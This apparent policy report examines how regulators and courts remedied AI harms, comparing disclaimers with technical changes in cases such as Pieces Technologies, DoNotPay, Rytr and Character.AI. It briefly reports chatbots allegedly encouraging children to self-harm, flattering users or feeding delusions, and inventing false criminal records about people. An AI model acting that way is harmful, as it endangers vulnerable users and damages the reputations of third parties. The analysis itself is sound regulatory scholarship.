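In the United States, the companies had made bolder claims. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, according to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024). Pieces denied this but settled in 2024.

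Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had announced its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate is per summary, it implies that fewer than 54 of them contained a severe error. At a rate of one in 1,000, 5,400 would have contained one. That difference matters to a hospital, but the settlement does not establish which figure is closer to the truth.

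Pieces must instead disclose what any accuracy measure it advertises means and how it calculates that measure. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces can hire an independent auditor as an alternative. The company must also tell customers about harms and misuses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover, and must not make misleading claims about accuracy. The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which Troutman Pepper (2024) notes includes no admission that Pieces broke the law.

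These duties govern what Pieces says about the product. The company could comply by publishing a worse error rate or by no longer advertising one, without changing the software. Either way, it would still have to disclose known harms. Disclosure could plausibly lead to better software, because hospitals are professional buyers and could reject a product whose stated error rate is too high. But that depends on the hospitals, and the settlement sets no limit on errors.

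The agreement runs until 2029, and Texas can monitor compliance. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one year on request. Pieces also insisted that its hallucination rate was correct and that the agreement dealt only with that rate. Paxton's office had presented the settlement as a matter of patient safety, which Pieces said misrepresented the agreement.

The FTC's order against DoNotPay is similar. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, which generated legal documents and gave advice. The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its quality. The final order, issued in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

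DoNotPay may no longer claim that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. The rule also covers its other internet services and comparisons with any other profession, according to the FTC's summary of the proposed order. Acceptable evidence includes tests and studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable.

This requirement could lead to a better product, but only if DoNotPay wants to make the claim again, because it would then have to test the service and might have to improve it to pass. If it advertises a cheap way to fill in legal forms instead, it can keep selling the same documents without testing them. People who commented on the proposed order asked for more, including strict limits on the personal data the company collects. The FTC declined, saying the order was meant to stop DoNotPay from repeating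 its "core deceptive conduct", which was overstating what the service could do.

In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, barely better than a coin toss. The consent order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to inform customers about the case. It does not require the company to improve the detector or stop selling it.

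### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr was the exception among these FTC cases, because the order restricted what the company could sell. Its AI writing service included a tool that turned a few words from a subscriber into a detailed customer review of an experience no customer had had. The FTC's complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews and that 114 had each generated more than 1,000. One subscriber had produced reviews for garage door repair companies across the country.

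The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 2024 banned Rytr from selling or advertising any service "dedicated to" or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials. The ban, which would have lasted twenty years, removed a feature but did not limit what the underlying model could write. A customer could still ask Rytr's general writing assistant for a review, as long as the company did not offer the assistant for that use.

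In a joint comment, three consumer groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict its output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk, which would have required an output filter. The FTC (2024) replied that the ban on services dedicated to generating reviews was broad enough. Another group wanted Rytr to assess the effects of its AI services and keep records of its training data, but the agency said this went beyond the scope of the case.

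The FTC cancelled the order a year later, on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent. By then Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the order in 2024, chaired the agency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The cancellation was the first FTC action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy.

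The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint did not describe a violation. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, for instance if its product is inherently deceptive or it has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a review generated by Rytr's tool, or that Rytr knew of anyone doing so. The complaint also acknowledged a legitimate use, since an honest customer could have the tool draft a review and then edit it. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers.

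The comparison with pencils leaves out volume. A review generator can write 10,000 convincing reviews for one subscriber, and it is hard to think of an honest reason to want that many. The FTC relied on this point in its 2024 letters and stressed that the case did not condemn review generators in general. The objection about publication is still strong, because fake reviews deceive consumers only when somebody posts them, and the complaint did not address that step.

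The FTC reversed the Rytr order over whether Rytr had broken the law, so the reversal does not show that the FTC lacks the power to restrict an AI product. But it did remove the product restriction, and Rytr is free to sell its review generator again. The orders about claims survived. DoNotPay still needs evidence before it compares its service to a lawyer, and the FTC cited that case in the cancellation as an example of enforcement it would continue.

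### State action on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots such as Character.AI pose a harder problem for consumer law. Parents and attorneys general allege that some of the app's characters have encouraged children to harm themselves. Describing the app more honestly would address only part of that complaint, because the alleged harm comes from the conversations.

State attorneys general began with investigations and letters. The Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into Character.AI and other online services in 2024 under the state's child protection and privacy laws. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Replika's maker, about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* describes the letter as a demand that companies stop harming children. In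 December, 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen companies for stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Such letters carry the threat of a lawsuit but do not require a company to change anything.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's two founders as defendants. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

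The effect of an injunction would depend on which of Kentucky's accusations it addresses. The state says Character.AI misled parents by presenting the app as safe and suitable for minors. The company could fix that with a higher age rating and a blunt warning. Kentucky also says the characters encouraged harmful behaviour and the company failed to intervene effectively. An injunction on that point would have to cover what the characters say to children, or whether children can talk to them at all.

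In October 2025, before Kentucky sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. This was in substance a technical remedy, and it went much further than the warnings in the Italian cases. But the company announced it as its own decision, after lawsuits by families and pressure from the states, so it cannot be credited to Kentucky's suit. Because the restriction is voluntary, it is also easier to reverse than one in a court order, and it protects only the children whom the age checks recognise.

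Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several of the families' suits. Google was a defendant alongside the founders, whom it had rehired. The agreements covered the case of Megan Garcia, a mother from Florida, and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that by the end of July the parties had also signed agreements in the Colorado cases and were waiting for judges' approval, which was required because the claimants were minors.

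These settlements are private, and the companies did not disclose the terms when they announced the agreement in January. They may have promised the families changes to the app as well as money, but a parent deciding whether to let a child use it can't know whether they did.

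## How often is the remedy a notice, and how often a technical change?

There appears to be no published count of AI enforcement cases by kind of remedy. Of the 24 concluded cases in the tally below, 17 ended in a technical remedy. Almost every data protection case ended in a technical remedy, although few of these remedies concerned the system's answers. Most consumer protection cases ended in notices.

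### What the existing counts measure

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) is the closest thing to a register of American cases. It tracks 307 enforcement activities by state attorneys general and privacy regulators since 2020, of which only 36 concern AI. The law firm sorts the activities by subject and by money paid, and finds that 196 of 259 investigations and actions involved no payment. The firm says these cases often end in a consent order or other binding terms, but the dataset has no closing dates, so some of the 196 may still be open. Seven of the 12 AI entries from January to April 2026 are guidance, advisories or enforcement frameworks, which demand nothing of any particular company.

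In Europe, CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) recorded 2,685 fines under the GDPR by March 2026. A count of fines doesn't show what else a company had to do, and it misses cases that ended without a fine, such as Ireland's case against X.

For *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), Chien, Zink and Chen searched legal databases and the web for American cases and found 15. They describe what several companies had to change. They think a complete count is not feasible because courts and agencies keep separate records and follow different rules on what to publish.

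Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 AI incidents from a public database, including those where no authority acted. Those responsible for the harm made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. The system's design changed in 10.6%, and a product or feature was discontinued in 4.4%. AI companies took part in 109 of the 112 design changes. Regulators took part in design changes in 0.8% of the 1,060 incidents.

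*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) reports some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 incidents. The two nearest categories in the study by Xiao and colleagues, discontinuation and the removal of content or products, together cover at most 16%. The studies use different databases, but the difference in method probably explains part of the gap. Mumtaz and colleagues searched incident reports automatically for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", so a report that merely quotes someone demanding a shutdown could match.

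*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extracts countermeasures from 6,893 news articles and adds a category for legal and enforcement actions. It counts articles, so a famous case can be counted many times. None of these studies can show what share of enforcement cases ended in a notice, because most incidents never become enforcement cases.

### How the tally codes a case

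The tally covers cases from 2019 to 2026 that ended in a known remedy and either concerned an AI system or produced an order that applied to a company's models. A case counts as concluded once an authority or court has imposed or accepted the remedy, even if a fine or another inquiry followed. The tally groups cases by the subject of the complaint: personal data handling, consumer deception, or discrimination. The FTC's privacy cases therefore count as data protection, although the FTC is a consumer agency.

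Most rows cover cases from earlier sections. The FTC deletion orders come from a list in Margot Kaminski's 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, and the discrimination cases come from Chien and colleagues.

Many cases ended in several measures. The tally codes each case by the strongest measure that someone with access to the company could check. From weakest to strongest, the codes are notice, terms change, opt-out and technical. A specific change, such as deleting a model or adding an age check, needs no metric because the company has either made it or not. A pledge to "invest in technology" or to reduce errors counts as a notice remedy unless it includes a metric, because without one nobody could show that the company had fallen short.

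ChatGPT's return to Italy in 2023 is a mixed case. Of the Garante's nine conditions, three concerned notices and a media campaign, two concerned objection forms, and one concerned the legal basis OpenAI cited for training. These six alone would make the case an opt-out. The seventh, the only one about ChatGPT's answers, required a tool to correct or erase false personal data. That would have been a technical remedy, but OpenAI had no such tool ready when ChatGPT returned, so there was no finished change to check. The last two conditions concerned children's access. The case still counts as technical because the age gate changed who could use the service, and anyone could check it by trying to sign up as a 12-year-old.

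The table's last column records whether anyone had to measure what the system outputs or decides. "No" means no such requirement is known.

| Group | Authority or court | Company | Year | Strongest remedy | Test of behaviour required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | FTC | Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Technical: model deletion | No |
| Data protection | FTC | Everalbum | 2021 | Technical: model deletion | No |
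| Data protection | FTC | Kurbo and WW (Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Technical: model deletion | No |
| Data protection | FTC | Edmodo | 2023 | Technical: model deletion | No |
| Data protection | FTC | Ring | 2023 | Technical: model deletion | No |
| Data protection | FTC | Avast | 2024 | Technical: model deletion | No |
| Data protection | Garante (Italy) | OpenAI | 2023 | Technical: age checks | No |
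| Data protection | Garante (Italy) | Luka (Replika) | 2023–25 | Technical: age checks | No, but the Garante checked the age gate |
| Data protection | Garante (Italy) | DeepSeek | 2025 | Technical: ban | No |
| Data protection | DPC (Ireland) | X (Grok) | 2024 | Technical: posts kept out of training | No |
| Data protection | DPC (Ireland) | Meta | 2025 | Technical: output filter and removal of identifying details | Yes, by Meta itself |
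| Data protection | ANPD (Brazil) | Meta | 2024 | Technical: minors' data kept out of training | No |
| Data protection | Privacy regulator (South Korea) | DeepSeek | 2025 | Opt-out | No |
| Data protection | Federal and provincial privacy offices (Canada) | OpenAI | 2026 | Technical: limits on answers about certain children | No |
| Consumer protection | Texas attorney general | Pieces Technologies | 2024 | Notice | No, an audit is optional |
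| Consumer protection | FTC | Rytr | 2024 | Technical: feature removal (cancelled in 2025) | No |
| Consumer protection | FTC | DoNotPay | 2025 | Notice | Only to repeat the claim |
| Consumer protection | FTC | Workado | 2025 | Notice | Only to repeat the claim |
| Consumer protection | AGCM (Italy) | DeepSeek | 2025 | Notice, with an unmeasured technical pledge | No |
| Consumer protection | AGCM (Italy) | Mistral AI | 2026 | Notice | No |
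| Consumer protection | AGCM (Italy) | ScaleUp (NOVA AI) | 2026 | Terms change | No |
| Discrimination | US Department of Justice | Meta | 2022 | Technical: performance target | Yes |
| Discrimination | FTC | Rite Aid | 2024 | Technical: five-year ban on facial recognition | Only for later systems |
| Discrimination | US federal court, class action | SafeRent | 2024 | Technical: changed tenant scoring | Only for a new score |

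### What the totals show

Thirteen of the 14 data protection cases ended in a technical remedy, as did 1 of the 7 consumer protection cases and all 3 discrimination cases. Of the seven cases without a technical remedy, five ended in a notice, one in a change to the terms and one in an opt-out.

In the data protection group, six of the 13 technical remedies were model deletions, two were age checks, two kept certain data out of training, and one was a ban on DeepSeek. Only the remaining two, Meta's output filter and OpenAI's Canadian commitment, limited what a chatbot could tell the people still using it. The ban was weaker than its classification suggests, because DeepSeek's chatbot was still answering questions in Italian ten months later.

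The six FTC deletion orders need particular caution because they were selected by outcome. They come from Kaminski's list, which covers only deletion orders. Adding a similar list of FTC privacy cases that ended in better notices would shift the total toward notices. It is also unclear how many models the orders destroyed. According to Locke Lord (2024), the complaints against Kurbo and Edmodo alleged that the companies had collected children's data without parental consent. A company can do that without training a model on the data, in which case there would be no models to delete.

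Deletion is also hard to verify from outside. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, points out that deletion orders depend on the company's own certification, sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum's report to the FTC was one such statement. X's undertaking in Ireland and Meta's exclusion of minors' data in Brazil are similarly hard to verify, because outsiders can't inspect the training data.

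The number of technical remedies under different rules would be:

| Rule | Data protection | Consumer protection | Discrimination | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As coded above | 13 of 14 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 17 of 24 |
| Pledges without a metric count as technical | 13 of 14 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 18 of 24 |
| FTC privacy cases count as consumer protection | 7 of 8 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 3 | 17 of 24 |
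| The six FTC deletion orders are left out | 7 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 11 of 18 |
| Deletions and training limits that only the company can confirm do not count | 5 of 14 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 24 |

Counting unmeasured pledges as technical remedies would reclassify only one case, DeepSeek's commitments to AGCM. OpenAI's unfinished correction tool doesn't affect the count, because the age checks already make that case technical. The count depends far more on whether one accepts companies' own claims about what they have deleted or left out of training. Without those claims, technical remedies fall from 17 of 24 to 9 of 24.

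Authorities required tests of system behaviour much less often than technical remedies. Only 2 of the 24 cases required a test unconditionally. Both were against Meta, which did the evaluation itself in the Irish case. In four other cases, the company must test only if it repeats an advertising claim or introduces a new system. An authority that orders a technical change therefore usually has no measurement of whether it worked.

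### What the tally misses

The tally is too small and selective to give a rate for all AI enforcement. It leaves out cases with no known remedy besides a fine, such as Italy's against Character.AI. It also leaves out the case against iTutor, a tutoring company accused of using recruiting software that rejected older applicants. The company settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but a settlement alone doesn't show whether the software had to change.

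The three German and Dutch court orders over false claims and sexualised images fit none of the three groups. Each order prohibits particular output, so including them would raise the total for technical changes to 20 of 27.

The tally also omits confidential settlements, such as those Character.AI and Google reached with families, and their terms could be stricter than anything in the table. It leaves out open cases as well, such as Kentucky's suit against Character.AI and Ireland's inquiries into Grok. At least five of the 15 discrimination cases that Chien and colleagues found were still pending in May 2025. If companies resist expensive technical changes for longer than they resist a new banner, notices will be overrepresented among the cases that close first, but the tally can't show whether that happens.

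Some companies changed their systems without being ordered to. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations with minors, and after the Holmen incident OpenAI had ChatGPT search the web when asked about people. The table omits both changes, although they went further than most of the remedies it lists. The tally does include measures that companies adopted before their cases closed. Mistral, for example, added its warnings months before AGCM accepted them as a commitment.

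Famous companies are probably overrepresented. Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek account for 8 of the 24 rows, partly because several countries acted against the same product. Troutman Pepper Locke says routine settlements are more informative than the headline cases but "much harder to find, collect, and analyze". Xiao and colleagues warn of the same bias in their incident data, which come mainly from news reports and other public sources. Neither count would include a regional lender that quietly changed its scoring model after a call from a regulator.

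The tally also records each remedy as the authority imposed or accepted it. Rytr's ban therefore counts as technical, although the FTC has since cancelled it. No consumer protection case in the table now has a technical remedy in force. More cancellations could follow. The White House review that led to the Rytr cancellation covers more than a dozen final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

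The FTC may also order fewer deletions in future. All of its deletion orders in the table date from 2019 to 2024. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador counted deleting data and algorithms among the remedies that "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The high share of technical remedies in the data protection group may therefore reflect an approach that the FTC is already abandoning.

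## Why do authorities accept notices?

Most of the consumer protection cases in the tally ended in notices, largely because of what authorities accused the companies of. Court rulings, small budgets, the FTC's current policy and the limits of the technology also matter, but none of them prevents authorities from ordering more technical changes than they have so far.

### When the offence is a missing warning

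Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main US consumer protection law, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explains in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that a company deceives people if a false statement or an omission misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. On this theory, a company can end the deception by supplying the missing fact, without changing the product.

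The same logic applies to Italy's hallucination cases, where AGCM accused three companies of failing to warn users, so warnings addressed the complaint. The FTC accused Workado of exaggerating its tool's accuracy. Workado could fix that by improving the tool or making more modest claims about it, and the order let the company choose. In the three discrimination cases, the complaints were about how the software treated people, which a label could not fix, and all three ended in technical remedies.

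But the authority chooses the charge, and the FTC can also call a practice unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A disclaimer is a weaker answer to that charge because the product itself causes the injury, though the company can still argue that users who knew the risk could have avoided it. The FTC used an unfairness theory against Rytr and obtained a ban on its review generator. It later cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a likely injury and had ignored the benefits of AI.

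The charge doesn't explain what happened in the data protection cases about false output. The European taskforce on ChatGPT said that warnings did not satisfy the accuracy principle, yet no authority has ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT more accurate about people. This is partly because the one-stop-shop rule moved Italy's accuracy charge to Ireland.

### What courts will enforce

In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an FTC order because it was too vague to enforce. LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had marked her documents folder for sharing, which exposed a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. The FTC found LabMD's data security unreasonable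 and ordered the company to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

The court assumed that LabMD had broken the law and asked only whether a judge could enforce the order. Judge Tjoflat, who wrote the opinion, imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's new programme lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge cannot tell who is right. If the judge requires x anyway and it fails, the FTC will ask for y and then z, until the court is running LabMD's data security. At the time, breaking an FTC order could cost up to $41,484 for each violation or each day it continued. The court warned that penalties of that size for disobeying an unclear order could violate the right to due process.

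An order to "take reasonable steps against hallucinations" would have the same weakness, whereas anyone can see whether a company displays a banner with the agreed wording. American agencies therefore have a reason to prefer notices, but they have an equally good reason to write precise technical orders. The LabMD court said that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it might have obtained a "narrowly drawn and easily enforceable order" to stop employees installing unauthorised programs. An order to switch off a feature, or to meet a stated error rate on a stated test, would be just as specific. All six of the FTC's deletion orders in the tally came after the LabMD ruling.

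The Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) limited how the FTC can get money from violators. The agency had sued Scott Tucker, a payday lender, directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek a "permanent injunction". The trial court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that an injunction governs future conduct and does not include returning past gains. To recover money for consumers, the FTC must now usually complete its own administrative proceedings and then sue under another section with stricter conditions. Section 13(b) had been the agency's main way to get money from first-time violators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

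The ruling probably weakened the FTC in negotiations, because a company that faces no large payment has less reason to offer an expensive redesign to settle. But the ruling did not affect the FTC's power to seek injunctions, and four of the six deletion orders came after it. Two of those four, against Kurbo and Edmodo, involved children's data, where a specific rule lets the FTC seek penalties for a first violation. Neither court decision can explain why AGCM or the Texas attorney general accepted notices, because neither authority acts under the FTC Act.

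### What agencies can afford to prove

Cohen and colleagues, writing from Georgetown University in July 2026, put much of the blame on underfunding by Congress, which they say leads enforcement agencies to settle early and avoid complicated cases. Agencies also lack clear powers to demand the technical records that would show how an algorithmic system works. This weakens their position in settlements as well as at trial, because a company concedes more to an agency that looks able to win.

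The paper also says that agencies underuse the powers they have. Officials may doubt that they know enough to redesign a product, or fear that a judge will reject the attempt or a politician will punish it. They therefore ask for organisational changes, such as a chief privacy officer. When the company breaks the law again, it can point to the people it hired and the audits it paid for, and the FTC usually responds with a small fine and another similar order. The paper acknowledges exceptions, including the multibillion-dollar fines against Facebook and Amazon.

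The paper's best counter-example is the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). After Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card with inadequate consumer protections, the CFPB stopped the bank from launching new consumer credit cards. So a settlement can restrict a product if the agency insists. The paper adds that the Trump administration has since "essentially dismantled" the CFPB. Because the paper offers examples rather than a count of settlements, and covers only American agencies, it shows how scarce resources can weaken a remedy but not how often they do.

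The case against Pieces Technologies fits this account well. The company advertised a rate of one severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries. Texas would have needed clinicians to check several thousand summaries against patients' records to distinguish that rate from one in 1,000. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five severe errors at the higher rate and probably none at the advertised one. Checking that sample would have taken weeks of skilled work with confidential files, whereas requiring the company to explain its advertised figure took almost no state resources.

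Public chatbots are much easier to examine than hospital software. Offlimits persuaded the Amsterdam court with screenshots, and Canada's privacy offices tested ChatGPT themselves. AGCM could have required DeepSeek to give its hallucination rates before and after the promised work in the report it already had to file. AGCM didn't need access to the model for that. Lack of capacity is therefore a better explanation for the hospital software cases than for the Italian chatbot cases.

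### The FTC's current policy

FTC officials also defend disclosure on principle. In a March 2026 speech, Mufarrige argued that markets work when both sides of a transaction have the information that matters to their decision. He added that information is costly and that more of it does not always help. A car buyer needs to know the full price, but details of how the engine works would probably confuse most people. Mufarrige (2025) said in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025* that individuals and families understand better than the government which products suit them, and that markets are usually too complex for top-down solutions. He accused the FTC's previous leadership of "backdoor-legislating through settlement". Both speeches give his personal views.

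Mufarrige called promoting American AI a top priority and said that acting against deception helps, because people adopt a new technology more readily when they trust the market. He criticized the Rytr order for condemning a service merely because someone could misuse it. By this standard, an order like Workado's is sufficient because it corrects a false claim and lets customers decide whether they still want the product.

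The same officials do order companies in other industries to change their conduct. In the March speech, Mufarrige praised a settlement with Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. The company must base patients' out-of-pocket costs on a drug's price after rebates instead of its inflated list price. Under a notice remedy, patients would have learned about the rebates but paid the same amount. The FTC expects the settlement to save patients up to $7 billion over ten years. Its leaders evidently accept substantive remedies when they can identify a harmful practice and estimate the benefit of ending it.

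In July 2026 the FTC went further towards treating disclosure as a remedy for deception. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is aimed at companies that steer their systems' answers away from what consumers reasonably expect, for instance to comply with Colorado's AI Act or another state law. The FTC says a company that does this for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers, but may avoid the charge by telling them truthfully what the model is designed to do.

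The proposal sets demanding conditions for such a notice. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could not bury the disclaimer in its terms of service, and would have to make it more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what consumers expect. The FTC is more lenient about hallucinations. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the agency attributes them to limits of technology and resources, not to design decisions, and does not think they violate Section 5 by themselves. If a chatbot invented a prison sentence for Erik Brandt, the FTC would presumably look for something more before finding a violation, such as a false claim about the chatbot's accuracy.

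Three digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that it would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making the agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). They think the rules on disclaimers make this problem worse. A company could raise a similar but stronger objection to an order that set an accuracy target for a chatbot's statements, because the target would govern the answers themselves. A cautious agency might therefore see a plain warning about errors as the legally safer option.

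The policy explains why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, but it can't explain every American notice. The FTC negotiated DoNotPay's settlement in 2024, when its leaders openly preferred substantive limits to notices, and still ended up with an order about advertising claims. This suggests that the deception charge mattered more than the leaders' views.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since taken a tougher line on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 he warned that the people behind "rogue" AI would be held accountable (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case, in which he warned against blaming developers for what others do with their tools. If a company must answer for what its agent does, warning customers that the agent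 may misbehave looks like a poor defence. It is unclear whether the FTC would apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's false statements.

### No method removes every hallucination

No company could obey an order to stop every hallucination, because current technology cannot eliminate false output, as AGCM and OpenAI have both acknowledged. Such an order would also be hard to enforce in the United States, because a judge can hold a company in contempt only if it could have complied, as the Eleventh Circuit noted in LabMD.

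This means authorities can't demand perfection, but they can still demand fewer errors. Each measure DeepSeek described to AGCM for reducing hallucinations involves a choice about how much to spend, which makes the FTC's distinction between technical limits and design decisions hard to maintain. Suppose a company could halve its chatbot's errors by running a web search before every answer, but decides against it because searches are expensive. The errors a search would have prevented then result from the company's decision, and the rest from the limits of the technology.

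Courts have also issued orders that a company can obey without perfecting its model. If Google cannot reliably filter out the statements that the Munich judges prohibited, it can switch off its AI summaries. X can comply with the Amsterdam ban by withdrawing Grok from its platform. Technical limits explain why no authority demanded a chatbot that is always right, but they don't explain why AGCM accepted a promise from DeepSeek that had no numerical target.

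### The case for notices

Notices are fast. Under its commitments, Mistral had one day to put the warning on its website, and ChatGPT returned to Italy within a month of the Garante's order. The alternative can be slow. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD in 2013, issued its order in 2016 and lost in court in 2018, by which time the laboratory had closed.

A long-lasting technical order may also hold back a technology that changes every few months. The FTC's orders would have run until at least 2036 against LabMD and for twenty years against Rytr. If an authority had ordered OpenAI in 2023 to correct GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning, the order might have had no effect on later models, or tied the company to a method its engineers would otherwise have replaced. A warning about errors still makes sense when the model changes. It also covers unforeseen mistakes and, unlike a crude filter, doesn't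 remove correct answers.

Cost matters most for small companies. ScaleUp cannot retrain the models behind its app, but it can add a banner. If authorities required technical changes in every case, they would bring fewer cases, and more users would get neither a warning nor a better product.

A notice is proportionate when users can easily protect themselves. Suppose a chatbot gets one train time in 50 wrong, and a missed train costs a traveller €30. Relying on the chatbot then costs an average of 60 cents per question, so it is worth spending half a minute checking the railway's website. The traveller may not realise this without a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Making the company cut its error rate to one in 500 might cost far more than the time spent on all those checks is worth, or lead the company to block all train questions. The warning works here because the person who reads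 it is also the one who would miss the train, and the correct time is easy to find.

Brandt is in a very different position. A prospective client asks the chatbot about him, reads that he went to prison for embezzlement and sees the warning underneath. Checking the court records might take an hour, and hiring another accountant costs nothing extra, so even a client who takes the warning seriously has little reason to check. Brandt loses the work and has no chance to object, because he never saw the answer or the warning. If the client copies the answer into an email to a colleague, the warning isn't copied with it.

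The same problem arises wherever the person harmed is not the user. Labelling a sexualised image as AI-generated doesn't remove the person's likeness from it, and a disclaimer shown to a landlord doesn't help a tenant whom the software has scored unfairly. Hospital software is less clear-cut. Patients don't see what Pieces discloses about its error rate, but their doctors may, and doctors have the full record and a professional duty to check it.

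## Do warnings change what users do or what the system produces?

A warning beside the chat box doesn't change what the chatbot writes. Its effect on users is probably small, although the best recent experiment tested labels on individual answers rather than the general banners that authorities usually accept. Warnings have had more effect in court, where they helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim.

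### Why a banner leaves the answers alone

A model's answer depends on its weights and on the text it receives, which includes the company's hidden instructions. The banner isn't part of that text, because the website or app displays it separately. Removing DeepSeek's Italian banner would therefore not change how likely the model is to make the same mistake.

Warnings inside an answer, which DeepSeek promised for medicine, law and finance, may affect the rest of the answer, depending on how the company adds them. If its software pastes in a fixed sentence, the rest stays the same, but if the company instructs the model to write the warning, that instruction becomes part of the input and may change the rest of the answer, perhaps by making it more hesitant. Someone would have to test whether that made the answer more accurate.

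A warning could still improve the system indirectly by driving users away. Enough users would have to take it seriously and know of a rival that makes fewer mistakes, and the company would have to find that losing them costs more than improving the model. A general warning doesn't help users find the better rival. The three chatbots in the Italian cases now carry nearly the same sentence, so users couldn't tell from it whether a chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers or 10%.

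Economists have long argued that a few careful customers can keep a seller in check on behalf of everyone else. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tested this for online contracts in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) by tracking visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. A banner is much harder to miss than a licence, but ScaleUp put its ban on medical use of NOVA AI in its terms, where very few users are likely to see it.

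Users think less of a chatbot when they catch its mistakes. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who saw web search results next to a model's answers were better at detecting hallucinations and rated the system lower. The paper calls this a dilemma for developers, since a feature that helps users find errors makes the product look worse. A warning banner puts much less pressure on the company because it never points to a particular error.

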